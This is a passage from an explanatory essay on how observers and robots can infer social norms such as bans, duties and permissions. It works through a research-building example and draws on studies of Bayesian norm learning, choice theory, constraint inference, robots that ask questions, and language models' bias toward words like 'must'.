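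The graph may have made the route evidence less useful. According to a later paper on the method, it was a tree, which has only one direct route between any two places. If travelers never double back, their route can count against a norm it breaks but can't support any norm, because they had no other route to avoid.

In a separate test with a 30% violation rate, seeing sanctions improved the learner's precision but reduced its recall. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that unrelated punishments may have made the learner avoid some acceptable routes. They nevertheless conclude that sanctions substantially improve recall, which doesn't match this result.

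### An unlimited set of norms

The 2016 method has to calculate the odds of every candidate norm separately, and the graph had 1,932 of them, so it can't be used if norms can have any number of conditions. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, avoid listing every candidate by generating norms from a grammar. The grammar gives "no norm" a starting probability of 50% and makes short, general norms more probable than long, specific ones.

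The program starts with a random norm and repeatedly tries replacing a randomly chosen part of it. It is more likely to keep a change if the new norm explains the observations better or was more probable to begin with. If the program runs for long enough, the share of time it spends on each norm reflects that norm's probability given the observations. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling.

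The grammar also includes permissions. In the main test, a simulated robot arm moved five blocks between three zones under a hidden rule with two parts:

- After putting a red block in zone 1, the robot must put the next block in zone 2.
- It may put square blocks in zone 3 regardless.

Without the second part, a square block that goes to zone 3 straight after a red one would be a violation. The permission therefore changes how probable the robot's behavior is, so the program can learn it. Cranefield and Dhiman call this strong permission, but their grammar allows permissions only as exceptions to an obligation or a prohibition. A permission that overrides nothing, such as the "visitors welcome" sign on the courtyard, would only make the rule longer, and so less probable before any behavior is observed. The program would therefore tend to leave it out.

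The program gave the highest probability to the true rule, or to one with the same effect, when the robot disregarded the rule in at most 25% of its runs. Above 25%, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation. Even at 55%, a robot that followed the program's most frequent answer had a precision of 82% and a recall of 94%.

On the older graph task, at a violation rate of 1%, the new method did about as well as the 2016 one, with slightly better precision and worse recall. At 30% it was somewhat worse on both. Its separate searches hadn't settled on the same distribution of answers. A standard measure of their disagreement, which should fall towards 1, rose from 1.05 to 1.24. Cranefield and Dhiman argue that the searches are still good enough to find the most probable norm, though not to estimate the probabilities of all the others.

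The robot test contains no sanctions. The program learns the rule because it assumes that the robot has no preference among the permitted zones, which is true in the simulation. A person who simply liked putting square blocks in zone 3 could mislead the program.

### Norms between countries

Most of these tests use simulations, but *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) applied the Bayesian approach to a year of news reports about governments. The study extracted about 514,000 sequences of events between pairs of countries, using 20 broad types of event such as threatening, disapproving and providing aid. The candidate norms were obligations and prohibitions, such as a rule that a country must or must not respond to one type of event with another.

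Nobody has a list of every government's possible plans, so the study used a statistical model that predicts each event from the ones before it. Adding norms to this model made it fit the data significantly better. This is some evidence that countries follow regular patterns in dealing with each other, but not that governments regard those patterns as binding. A country that answers threats with threats may do so out of habit or strategy. Even an official protest, which looks like a sanction, may be part of an unrelated quarrel.

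### Spite and bad manners

People also rebuke each other for personal reasons. Cranefield and colleagues allow for this with their 1% chance of unrelated punishment, but they treat each such punishment as independent, whereas someone with a grudge punishes repeatedly. If the receptionist dislikes people using the gallery and scolds two of them, the model's sanction ratio for a ban on the gallery is 98 × 98, or about 9,600 to 1.

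If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the receptionist would scold every gallery user even without a ban, then no number of scoldings from the receptionist can favor a ban by more than 50 to 1. A shared dislike limits evidence from avoidance in the same way. A rebuke from someone else would help more than a tenth from the receptionist.

Hart's second difference is a reason to also check whether offenders and bystanders accept the criticism. A visitor's apology is better evidence of a rule than a baffled look, although some people apologize whenever someone shouts at them. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to agents who often sanction trustworthy agents, but they haven't tested this.

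A rebuke may also be about how somebody did something. If a visitor runs through the gallery and a guard tells them off, the rule is probably against running. The learner can discover this only if its description of the situation includes speed.

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart points out that people teach the rules of etiquette and criticize those who break them, but don't usually speak of an obligation to follow them. He holds that rules impose obligations when the demand to conform is insistent and the pressure on offenders is serious, though he admits that the line between the two kinds of rule is vague.

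A learner that records only whether a sanction occurred would treat a raised eyebrow at a visitor's hat the same as a shout in the laboratory. Cranefield and colleagues use a single symbol for every sanction, so their method has this problem. Recording how severe each reaction is would help a robot decide which of two rules to break when it can't obey both. For example, it should be more willing to keep its hat on than to walk into somebody carrying acid.

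### When nobody objects

An action that draws no sanction may be permitted, or people may have let a violation pass. Hart denies that having an obligation simply means being likely to suffer for ignoring it. Someone who has bribed the police and the court still has a duty to report for military service, even with no chance of punishment. In *The Variety of Laws*, Hart adds that a criminal rule without its penalty would still be an intelligible standard of behavior.

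Silence after an act is therefore stronger evidence against a prohibition when people object to violations more often. The next table uses the same 1% chance of unrelated punishment and includes only the evidence from sanctions. Its two lowest punishment rates, 25% for littering and 5% for eating, come from one of Savarimuthu and colleagues' simulations.

| Chance that a violation draws a sanction | Effect of one sanctioned act on the odds of a ban | Effect of one unsanctioned act |
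|---|---|---|
| 98% | × 98 | × 0.02 |
| 25% | × 26 | × 0.75 |
| 5% | × 6 | × 0.95 |

If people object to 98% of violations, one walk through the laboratory without an objection is strong evidence that visitors may go there. If they object to only 5%, equally strong evidence would take about 76 such walks, and a single objection would outweigh about 35 of them. A learner that doesn't know how often people object should be much slower to infer a permission from silence than a prohibition from an objection.

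The learners in Savarimuthu and colleagues' simulations drop a norm if they stop seeing sanctions for breaking it. In one simulated society, the last punisher left at around step 463, and by step 560 nobody still believed in either of the two norms. Savarimuthu and colleagues recognize that sanctions can also disappear because everyone has accepted the norm and nobody breaks it. A learner that drops the norm in that case may be sanctioned for breaking it.

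The observer should also check who was there to object. If the chemists are at lunch, the observer learns little about the ban from seeing a visitor walk through the laboratory unchallenged. If three chemists see the visitor and go back to work, the visitor probably has permission to be there. But the rule might have an exception for this visitor, so the chemists could still shout at the next one.

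## Changing the options and the circumstances

Chemists who let one visitor through may have made an exception for that person. An exception can mislead an observer who is trying to learn the general rule, but it also shows what the visitor does when the rule no longer applies. Until now, visitors have nearly always had the same four routes, the same walking times and the same status in the building. If one of these changes, visitors who are obeying a ban may react differently from visitors who can't stand the smell.

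### Four changes

Suppose nobody in a short record has entered the laboratory. There are four possible explanations:

- An **absolute ban** keeps visitors out whatever it costs them.
- A **soft norm** weighs as much with visitors as three extra minutes of walking.
- A **dislike** of the smell also weighs as much as three extra minutes.
- Visitors have a **free choice** and nothing against the laboratory, and happened to go another way.

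As before, the probability of each route is proportional to e^(−minutes), where the weight of a norm or a dislike counts as minutes. The courtyard takes three minutes and is unpleasant enough to count as four. The table gives the chance that a visitor crosses the laboratory.

| What changes | Absolute ban | Soft norm | Dislike | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 6% | 6% | 56% |
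| The corridor is closed | 0% | 11% | 11% | 71% |
| Every other route takes three minutes longer | 0% | 56% | 56% | 96% |
| The visitor has a staff pass | 56% | 56% | 6% | 56% |
| The host says "go ahead" | 56% | 56% | 6% | 56% |

Closing the corridor has little effect on use of the laboratory, because the gallery is just as good. The observer learns more about the gallery, which the original three visitors never used. If law-abiding visitors now walk through it, it must be permitted. If the gallery closes too, everyone who obeys an absolute ban on the laboratory has to cross the courtyard, which shows that the courtyard is permitted.

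A longer detour is a better test of whether there is an absolute ban. At the usual walking times, seeing ten visitors stay out of the laboratory favors a ban over this dislike by less than 2 to 1. If every other route takes three minutes longer, the same observation favors a ban by about 3,700 to 1. But a dislike strong enough to make visitors walk 20 extra minutes would also keep them out, so the observer learns only that whatever keeps visitors out probably outweighs the extra walk.

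Changing the length of the detour can't distinguish the soft norm from the dislike, because both act as a fixed penalty on crossing the laboratory. A staff pass can, because it exempts the visitor from the rule but doesn't remove the smell. A visitor who crosses with a pass favors a norm over a dislike by about 9 to 1, and one who stays out favors a dislike by about 2 to 1. If six out of ten visitors with passes cross, the ratio is about 33,000 to 1 for a norm. If none do, it is about 2,000 to 1 for a dislike. The pass doesn't show whether the norm was absolute or soft, so finding that out also requires lengthening the detour.

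The observer should give the pass to people who didn't have one before. Comparing visitors with staff would be misleading, because staff may be used to the smell. The laboratory door should also have been unlocked all along. If the pass opens a lock, visitors may have stayed out because they couldn't get in.

The host's "go ahead" has the same effect as the pass only if the host has the authority to lift the ban and the visitor takes the words as permission rather than a request. A visitor who hears a request may go in out of politeness despite hating the smell. A host with that authority could instead tell the observer about the ban.

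Lifting a duty works the same way. Suppose the receptionist tells visitors that they don't have to sign the book today. If a duty was the only reason everyone signed, about 38% will still sign, based on the earlier figures. If everyone likes leaving their name, everyone will still sign.

### The last apple

Choice theory, a branch of economics, studies what people's choices from different menus, the sets of options available at one time, show about their preferences. In the simplest version, a person ranks all the options and takes the highest-ranked one on the menu. Removing an option the person wouldn't have taken should then not change the choice. A visitor who prefers the gallery when all four routes are open should still take it when the corridor closes.

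*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen that breaks this condition. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without, and politely goes without. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. A single ranking can't produce both choices, because it has to place either the apple or going without on top. But the guest is behaving sensibly, since taking one of two apples leaves one for somebody else. Similarly, a guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take that slice once a larger one appears.

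The inconsistency disappears if "the last apple" and "an apple with another one left" count as different options. This helps only if the observer already knows that being the last one matters, because an observer who can add any distinction after the fact can explain away every reversal.

Reversals can also occur without a norm. In another of Sen's examples, somebody accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person stays at home, because the offer reveals something about the acquaintance, not because tea has become forbidden. Similarly, if the receptionist starts offering gas masks for the laboratory, some visitors may stop using the gallery next door.

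Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. This suggests another test, which is to change who makes the choice. A guest who won't take the last apple out of politeness may happily eat it if the host puts it on their plate, but a guest who dislikes apples will leave it.

Bossert and Suzumura write a norm as a list of pairs, each with a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For the apple, the list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple on the menu "nothing or one apple". The guest then takes the best of what remains, so both choices fit a preference for apples. Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given and allow any list that leaves at least one option on every menu. An observer who had to guess the list could explain any behavior by assuming that the norm forbids everything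 the person didn't choose.

### Ruled out or ranked low

In *Rationalization*, Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) make such guesses testable by restricting what can be forbidden. They describe a decision maker, Dee, who takes the option she likes best among those she can justify to herself. They assume that if she can justify an option on a large menu, she can also justify it on any smaller menu that includes it. Adding an option, however, can remove a justification. Dee might be able to justify killing someone if the only alternative is to die herself, but not if a third option would save everyone.

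Suppose visitors may use the laboratory only while the corridor is closed. With all four routes open, a visitor takes the gallery. When the corridor closes, she takes the laboratory, although the gallery is still open. An observer who doesn't know the rule or the walking times can reason as follows:

1. She took the gallery from the full menu, so it was permissible then.
2. The menu has only become smaller, so the gallery is still permissible.
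3. She passed it up for the laboratory, so she prefers the laboratory.
4. The laboratory was also on the full menu, and she took something she likes less. Something must have ruled the laboratory out.

The same reasoning applies to an example in the paper. Dee goes to the movies when her only other option is work, but she goes to work when she could also visit a relative in the hospital. She must prefer the movie to work, so the option of visiting the hospital must have ruled the movie out.

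This method can't detect a permanent ban. If visitors may never enter the laboratory, closing other routes produces no reversal. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that in their basic theory, an observer can't infer preferences from consistent choices, because Dee's constraints might determine every choice. They propose assuming no more constraints than are needed to explain the choices. An observer who followed this advice would conclude that visitors dislike the laboratory.

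The method also gives the wrong answer in the apple case. The theory assumes that adding options can only make an action harder to justify. Since the guest took an apple when there were two, the theory implies that taking one is still permissible when there is only one. The guest took nothing when there was only one, so the observer would conclude that the guest prefers nothing to an apple. But a second apple actually makes taking one easier to justify. Cherepanov and colleagues point out the same limit with Sen's example of someone who is reluctant to take the most comfortable chair. An observer therefore has to know in advance whether, under a given norm, adding options makes an action easier or harder to justify.

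Even where the assumption holds, some preferences remain ambiguous. In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, people could watch a film alone or next to a person in a wheelchair. Most sat with the person when both rooms showed the same film, but sat alone when the films differed. The natural explanation is that they wanted to avoid the person and needed an excuse. Cherepanov and colleagues imagine that Dee makes these four choices:

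| Menu | Dee's choice |
|---|---|
| Film 1 alone, or film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger |
| Film 2 alone, or film 1 with the stranger | Film 2 alone |
| Film 1 alone, or film 2 alone | Film 1 alone |
| All three | Film 2 alone |

The last two choices show that Dee prefers film 1 to film 2 when she is alone, so a preference for film 2 doesn't explain why she sat alone. But she may still like the stranger's company best and be unable to justify choosing it when film 2 is available. To rule this out, the observer needs outside information, such as Dee's membership in a religious organization that values helping people. If she belongs to one, she could presumably have justified joining the stranger, so she must not have wanted to. Cherepanov and colleagues show that assumptions about what Dee can justify may help to identify her preferences, but assumptions about what she can't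 justify never do.

Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, assumes more about the excuses. Each one must be a complete ranking of the options that, in the decision maker's view, a good and reasonable person might have. Under this assumption, Dee must prefer film 1 alone to film 1 with the stranger. Suppose instead that she liked company best, followed by film 1 alone and then film 2 alone. She chose film 2 alone, her least favorite, from all three options, so every ranking she can justify must put it on top. But she also chose film 1 alone over film 2 alone, which none of those rankings would justify. The argument depends on the choice from all three options, which Snyder and colleagues never offered.

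If the observer knows what a person really wants, Ridout's criterion is simple. Something has ruled out an unchosen option if the person likes it at least as much as the one they chose. In Ridout's example, a person divides $30 that they earned together with two others, one of whom earned more than they did and one less.

| Split | The person | Higher earner | Lower earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | $12 | $6 |
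| B | $10 | $14 | $6 |
| C | $10 | $10 | $10 |

The person likes A best, then B, then C. Offered A or B, the person can justify choosing A as the more equal split. Offered A or C, the person can justify choosing A because it rewards good work. When all three are available, C is the most equal split and B best rewards good work, so neither reason justifies A, and the person takes B. The model predicts that the person will still take B if A is removed, so switching to C would refute it.

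Real preferences are sometimes observable. Ridout cites an experiment in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when somebody else carried them out. But people who are watched repeatedly may avoid an excuse that conflicts with one they have just used, to look consistent. Ridout therefore recommends separating the decisions, for example with a distracting task.

Something other than a norm may have ruled an option out. Cherepanov and colleagues note that a theory in which people overlook some of their options has the same formal structure as theirs. A visitor who overlooks the laboratory when four routes are signposted, but notices it when three are, would produce the same reversal as the rule about the corridor. Evidence that the visitor had seen the door would exclude this explanation.

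### Several tasks, one rule

Programs that learn constraints seldom have demonstrations in which someone lifts a rule, but they can use demonstrations of people pursuing different goals under the same rule. In the maze experiment by Kim and colleagues, the program inferred false walls from a single task but found the real ones when it used ten tasks together.

The false walls arise because the program learns by comparing its own best behavior with the demonstrations. It usually behaves somewhat randomly, so it occasionally visits each place it can reach, and it does best by forbidding every place the demonstrators didn't visit. In the research building, the program would sometimes enter the courtyard, find no demonstration of a visitor doing so, and forbid entry.

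With several tasks, the program considers only constraints that all the demonstrators obeyed, and it has to choose one that works well on average across the tasks. Suppose some visitors come for a meeting, others to eat lunch in the courtyard, and others for a talk in a hall behind the laboratory. The program rules out a ban on the courtyard because the lunch visitors go there. A ban on the laboratory is still possible, and it helps to explain both the meeting visitors' route and the detour to the hall.

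Kim and colleagues prove that the number of tasks needed for good average performance grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so doubling the candidates adds only a fixed number of tasks. If there are few enough candidates, one task may be enough. When the program was given the form of the constraint, a simple limit on a robot's speed or position, it recovered the limit from a single task. When the researchers added random errors to the demonstrator's movements, the program no longer found the exact limit, but it still learned to earn more reward than the demonstrator while being just as safe.

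Varying the visitors' tasks, like lengthening the detour, changes only how much they would gain by crossing the laboratory. It therefore can't tell a norm from a dislike that everyone shares.

Recent work extends this approach but doesn't remove the limit. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the method of Kim and colleagues and still requires a known reward. Shah and colleagues' program sorts unlabeled demonstrations into groups with similar preferences, then looks for constraints that fit all the groups together. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, then transfers each one to new, randomly generated environments and trains a new policy there. A formula that merely describes the demonstrators' old route should do badly in this test, but one that accurately describes what they disliked could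 do well.

A similar result holds for rewards. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an observer in the paper's setting can't identify the reward from one expert in one environment, and needs experts in at least two sufficiently different environments. A single expert whose environment changes would also be enough, as long as the reward stays the same. But the "reward" here is whatever explains the behavior, so it would include the weight of any soft norm the expert obeys.

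### Choosing what to change

If an observer can decide what happens next, some changes are worth far more than others. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deliberately varies the environments in which an expert acts, in order to learn the expert's reward. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do something similar for constraints by choosing where each demonstration starts and ends:

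1. The program finds the points where earlier demonstrations pressed against a limit, such as the corner of an obstacle that the demonstrator walked around.
2. From these points, it estimates the limit's shape and how uncertain each part of it is, and draws several plausible versions.
3. In each version, it finds the most uncertain point on the boundary.
4. It picks a start and a goal near that point, so that the shortest safe path between them probably touches the boundary there.
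5. It asks for a demonstration between the two and repeats the process.

In the building, this would mean scheduling a visitor's appointments on opposite sides of the suspected area. Another visitor walking from the lobby to the meeting room would add little evidence.

Qiu and colleagues compared the method with picking starts and goals at random. In a test with a simple wheeled robot, on the hardest of three obstacle shapes, the learner correctly classified 99.6% of points as safe or unsafe using the method, compared with 94.9% using random picks. With a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. In both cases, the demonstrators were programs that took the shortest safe path they could find, and the learner was given this information.

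The method needs no demonstrations that break the constraint, but its requests may not be safe. The settings in these tests required only a 30% or 55% estimated chance that a chosen start or goal was allowed. An observer who used these settings in the research building might ask a visitor to wait in a forbidden room. The visitor's refusal would be informative, but the method doesn't use refusals.

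Changing who or what is moving can also help. The heavy delivery robot had to slow down well before the laboratory door because it couldn't stop quickly. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that a skilled operator behaves the same whether the rule forbids only the failure itself or also every situation from which failure is unavoidable. Watching the same operator with a lighter robot would help to tell these rules apart. If the operator drives it at full speed past the point where the heavy robot had to brake, the rule doesn't forbid full speed there.

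### If the rule changes too

The comparisons so far assume that the rule stays the same unless somebody deliberately lifts it. Kim and colleagues, for example, assume one constraint for all tasks. But the management might let visitors cross the laboratory whenever the corridor is closed. An observer who sees them do so could conclude that they had only mildly disliked crossing it, although they had been obeying an absolute ban while the corridor was open.

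The observer can make the rule constant again by including the condition in it, as in "stay out of the laboratory while the corridor is open." The rule about the last apple is also constant, although the options it forbids depend on what is in the basket. But if the observer allows a new condition for every change, each day can have its own rule, with only that day's record as evidence. A single day's record can't show whether an avoided route was forbidden or disliked.

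*Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) distinguishes two ways in which motives can depend on context. People may care about different properties of the options in different contexts. For example, a visitor running from a fire stops caring whether a room is closed to visitors. People may also care about the context itself, as when a visitor always checks whether the corridor is open before deciding whether the laboratory is acceptable. In both cases, the observer can learn from changes by assuming that only a few properties matter and that they matter in the same way every time.

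Ridout allows the standard to vary between situations but assumes that what the person really wants stays the same. The set of acceptable excuses shrinks as the pressure to justify oneself rises, so a visitor who uses an excuse in front of three chemists should also be able to use it when alone. If the visitor's choices don't fit this pattern, the model is wrong.

The size of a reaction can also show that the rule has changed. In the earlier table, closing the corridor raises the share of visitors with a mild dislike who cross the laboratory from 6% to only 11%, because the gallery is still open and just as quick. If the share instead jumps from zero to about 70%, visitors are behaving as if they had a free choice, and the closure has probably lifted a ban. To check this, the observer could keep the corridor open but make it very slow, for example with a long queue. Visitors would have just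 as much reason to avoid the corridor, but an exception for closures wouldn't apply, so they should stay out of the laboratory. They should also stay out once the corridor is back to normal. If they keep using the laboratory then, they may not have known about the shortcut before.

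## Asking people and adding written rules

An observer who can hand out staff passes and arrange queues can usually also ask somebody. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find an action's category in a given context:

| May I do it? | May I leave it undone? | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Obligatory | Signing the book |
| Yes | Yes | Optional | Taking the gallery |
| No | Yes | Forbidden | Crossing the laboratory |
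| No | No | None, if obligations never conflict | – |

One yes-or-no answer isn't enough to tell three categories apart. But if the answer to "May I do it?" is no, the learner can skip the other question, because someone who may not do something must be allowed to leave it undone. Classifying all five actions in the research building therefore takes nine questions: one for the laboratory and two for each of the other four.

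If visitors obey the rules, the learner can skip some of these questions. The original three visitors took the corridor, so taking it is allowed, and the learner needs to ask only whether visitors may skip it. For the courtyard, which nobody crossed, the learner needs to ask only whether crossing is allowed. This leaves five questions. The ten later visits show that the corridor and the gallery are both optional, so three remain: whether visitors may skip the book, cross the laboratory or cross the courtyard.

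A learner that cares about combinations, such as a duty to take one of two optional routes, has to ask about those too.

### Asking fewer questions

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of facts a rule could depend on. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the visitor has a pass or whether an experiment is running, produce 1,024 contexts and up to 2,048 questions about each action.

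Asking which facts matter is usually better. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes work by Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz, who distinguish three kinds of question a robot can ask. A label query asks whether an example is right, a demonstration query asks the teacher to show something, and a feature query asks whether some feature matters. Ten feature queries might reveal that only the pass and the experiment affect the rule. That leaves four contexts and at most eight more questions, for a total of at most 18 instead of 2,048. Cakmak and Thomaz found that 82% of the questions people asked while learning were feature queries, although these are the hardest for a robot to come up with.

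A learner can also ask about several actions at once. Suppose each route has a 1% chance of being closed to visitors, independently of the others, and the learner wants to know about ten routes. The answer to "May visitors use all of these?" is yes about 90% of the time. If the learner asks about each route separately only when the answer is no, it needs about two questions on average instead of ten.

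It can be more useful to ask about the action whose status is more certain. After the ten later visits, the odds of a ban were about 21 to 1 for the laboratory and 1 to 47 for the courtyard, so the learner is surer about the courtyard. Suppose a robot may need either route, and again loses 10 points for breaking a ban and 1 point for needlessly avoiding a permitted route. Avoiding the laboratory then has an expected loss of 1/22, or about 0.05 points, and using the courtyard has an expected loss of 10/48, or about 0.21 points. Asking about the courtyard is therefore worth over four times as much as asking about the laboratory.

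A robot with a particular job can ignore every question that doesn't affect the job. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has no plan whose side effects it knows to be acceptable. It has to find a safe plan, or prove that there isn't one, by asking about as few side effects as possible. For example, a robot with a trolley might have three plans when the corridor is closed:

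- prop open the gallery door and move a display case
- prop open the gallery door and roll over a carpet
- switch off the laboratory's alarm

It should ask about the gallery door before the display case or the carpet, because a no would rule out two plans. If the answer about the alarm is also no, no safe plan exists. Finding the best series of questions takes a lot of computing, but Zhang, Durfee and Singh proved that their problem has a property called adaptive submodularity, which means roughly that a question's expected value never grows as other answers come in. Because of this property, choosing the best next question each time works well, and in their tests it was nearly optimal.

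*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by the same researchers, chooses questions to limit the robot's worst-case loss from not knowing what else the user would allow. In both papers the robot treats a side effect as forbidden until the user permits it. Neither method asks about duties, so a robot using either method could find an acceptable route to the meeting room and still walk past the book.

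### Pepper's thirty questions

Ayub and Wagner, whose table of permissions and intervals came up earlier, tested question-asking on a real robot, Pepper. They drove it to ten rooms at Penn State University: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. In each room, Pepper filmed for 20 seconds and guessed the kind of room, and the experimenter typed the correct answer. Pepper was right in eight of the ten rooms, counting the times it correctly said it didn't know that kind of room yet.

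It then asked up to three questions about whether it was permitted to do one of six things, such as walking, listening or talking quietly. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three to avoid annoying people. The three questions took about ten seconds.

Pepper asked three questions in each of ten rooms, which is enough to ask about six actions in five kinds of room. But it chose its questions at random. Its final table has six blanks and six entries with mixed answers, so it must have asked six questions again in a second room of the same kind and got a different answer every time. The other 18 entries are each based on a single answer, so their full certainty looks unjustified. "Library" may be too broad a context if one library allows quiet talking and another doesn't.

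The order of the answers also seems to matter more than it should. For talking quietly in a library, Pepper got a no and then a yes, and its interval became 0 to 0.5, which counts against permission. In the kitchens it also got one of each, but the interval was 0.5 to 1, presumably because the yes came first.

The mixed entry for being quiet in a library is stranger. Its interval is 0.5 to 1, so one of the two answers was apparently that Pepper was not permitted to be quiet there. Perhaps the experimenter took "permitted" to mean "optional", and being quiet in a library often isn't optional. Pepper had no way of finding this out, because it never asked whether it could leave an action undone.

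The study shows that a robot can collect norms this way in about a minute per room, but it is a weak test of whether the norms are right. One experimenter typed all the answers, basing them on earlier research, and Pepper never had to act on what it learned.

### "Can", "may" and "should"

English has no set of words that matches the three categories. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, the work on a system that learns norms from sentences, uses this translation:

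| Wording | Category |
|---|---|
| "Ought to", "should", "must", or a plain command such as "Sit in church" | Obligatory |
| "You can", "you may" | Optional |
| "Should not", "must not", "cannot", "do not" | Forbidden |
| "Can I?", "May I?" | Permitted (obligatory or optional) |

"Can" means different things in statements and in questions because of what people expect a helpful speaker to say. If signing were compulsory, a helpful receptionist would say "you must sign", so "you can sign" suggests that visitors may also decline. A visitor who asks "Can I sign?" only wants to know whether signing is forbidden, so a plain yes leaves open whether they have to.

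The translation misses some distinctions. "You must turn left to get to the meeting room" describes the floor plan, and "you can get there through the laboratory" may mean only that the door is unlocked. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* acknowledges these other meanings of "must" and "can", but its rules don't distinguish them from obligation and permission. The rules also treat "should" like "must", so they would turn a receptionist's advice, "you should take the corridor", into a duty. The table also has no entry for "you don't have to", the natural way to tell a visitor that a duty doesn't apply.

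The system extracted a norm from all 100 test sentences that contained one, but also from four of the 135 that didn't. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These results show that it applies its translation reliably, but not that the translation matches what speakers mean.

Speakers also contradict each other. In the paper's main example, a bus driver tells the system "You may eat on the bus." Two friends say not to, a stranger says "You should", and a sign reads "You can". Each statement counts as evidence of strength 0.9 for one category, and the remaining 0.1 stays uncommitted. After all five statements, the system assigns about 0.47 each to "optional" and "forbidden" and about 0.04 to "obligatory". It puts the chance that eating is permitted at about 52%, within a very narrow interval.

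Most people would trust the driver and the sign, which have some authority over the bus, and suspect that the friends just dislike the smell of food. The system records the source of each statement, so it could give the driver more weight, but in this example it weights all sources equally. It also ignores the order of the statements, which a newer system, in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), takes into account. If somebody forbids an action and later permits or requires it, the newer system infers that the speaker now considers it permissible. This works when, for example, a manager closes the laboratory on Monday and opens it on Tuesday.

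### What "must" does to a language model

A language model can handle far more varied sentences than hand-written rules can, but words like "must" can mislead it. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday sentences that described no real obligation and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They asked models whether each sentence was deontic (concerned with duty or permission), with and without the added words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified 2% of the sentences as deontic without these words and 98% with them. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the share rose from 0% to 54%. Averaged over the models, "must" had the largest effect (86% classified as deontic) and "have to" the smallest (64%).

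People respond to these words as well, but less strongly. Here are average ratings from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation):

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Real duties, without the added word | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Real duties, with it | 4.17 | 4.95 |
| Everyday sentences, without it | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday sentences, with it | 3.33 | 4.90 |

The errors in the top row may be the more serious problem for learning norms. People recognized many unstated duties, and GPT-4o missed nearly all of them.

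The bias depends partly on how the researchers worded the question. "You should take an umbrella" does express a norm of a sort, so calling it deontic isn't clearly wrong. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. Some other models still answered yes much more often when the words were there.

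Models made fewer mistakes when the prompt included two example sentences of each kind and asked them to reason about the meaning. The average share of everyday sentences they labeled deontic fell from 88% to 28%, while the share for real duties stayed at 95%. The added words also made little difference when models read 110 stories about people who couldn't meet an obligation and judged whether those people still had to comply. The study covers only English and a few models, all now old.

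Newer models use fewer words of obligation than people do when they give advice. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) counted about 50 such words per 10,000 in human advice and between 13 and 34 in advice from eleven language models. A program that collected duties by searching a model's advice for "must" and "should" would find too few.

Models also have trouble with the logic of the categories. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent about whether an obligatory action is permitted. In deontic logic, it always is. Some of the mistakes may come from the everyday meaning of "may". A learner can avoid the problem by asking "Is it against the rules to sign?" and "Is it against the rules not to sign?"

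### Asking what others would say

People may answer even a clearly worded question with their own opinion rather than the rule. The receptionist who dislikes people using the gallery might say that visitors are not allowed to use it.

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber measured norms separately from what people want. They asked 199 people to rate how socially appropriate various actions were, on a four-point scale without a neutral option. At the end, they picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. This gave raters a reason to predict what others would say rather than report their own preferences.

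The actions came from two versions of an economic game. In one, a player has $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger who has nothing. In the other, both have $5, and the player can give money or take it. Both versions allow the same final splits. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate):

| Player / stranger | Giving version | Average rating | Taking version | Average rating |
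|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 / $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 / $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Do nothing | 0.93 |
| $0 / $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

The norm applies to the action and not just the result, since ending up with $6 was mildly appropriate for a player who gave away $4 but mildly inappropriate for one who took $1.

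Other people then played the game for real money. Krupka and Weber modeled a player's choice as depending on the money and the action's rating, with the rating multiplied by how much the player cares about norms. They found that differences in the ratings could explain almost all the differences in behavior between versions of the game, and that players would give up about $5 to take an appropriate action instead of an inappropriate one.

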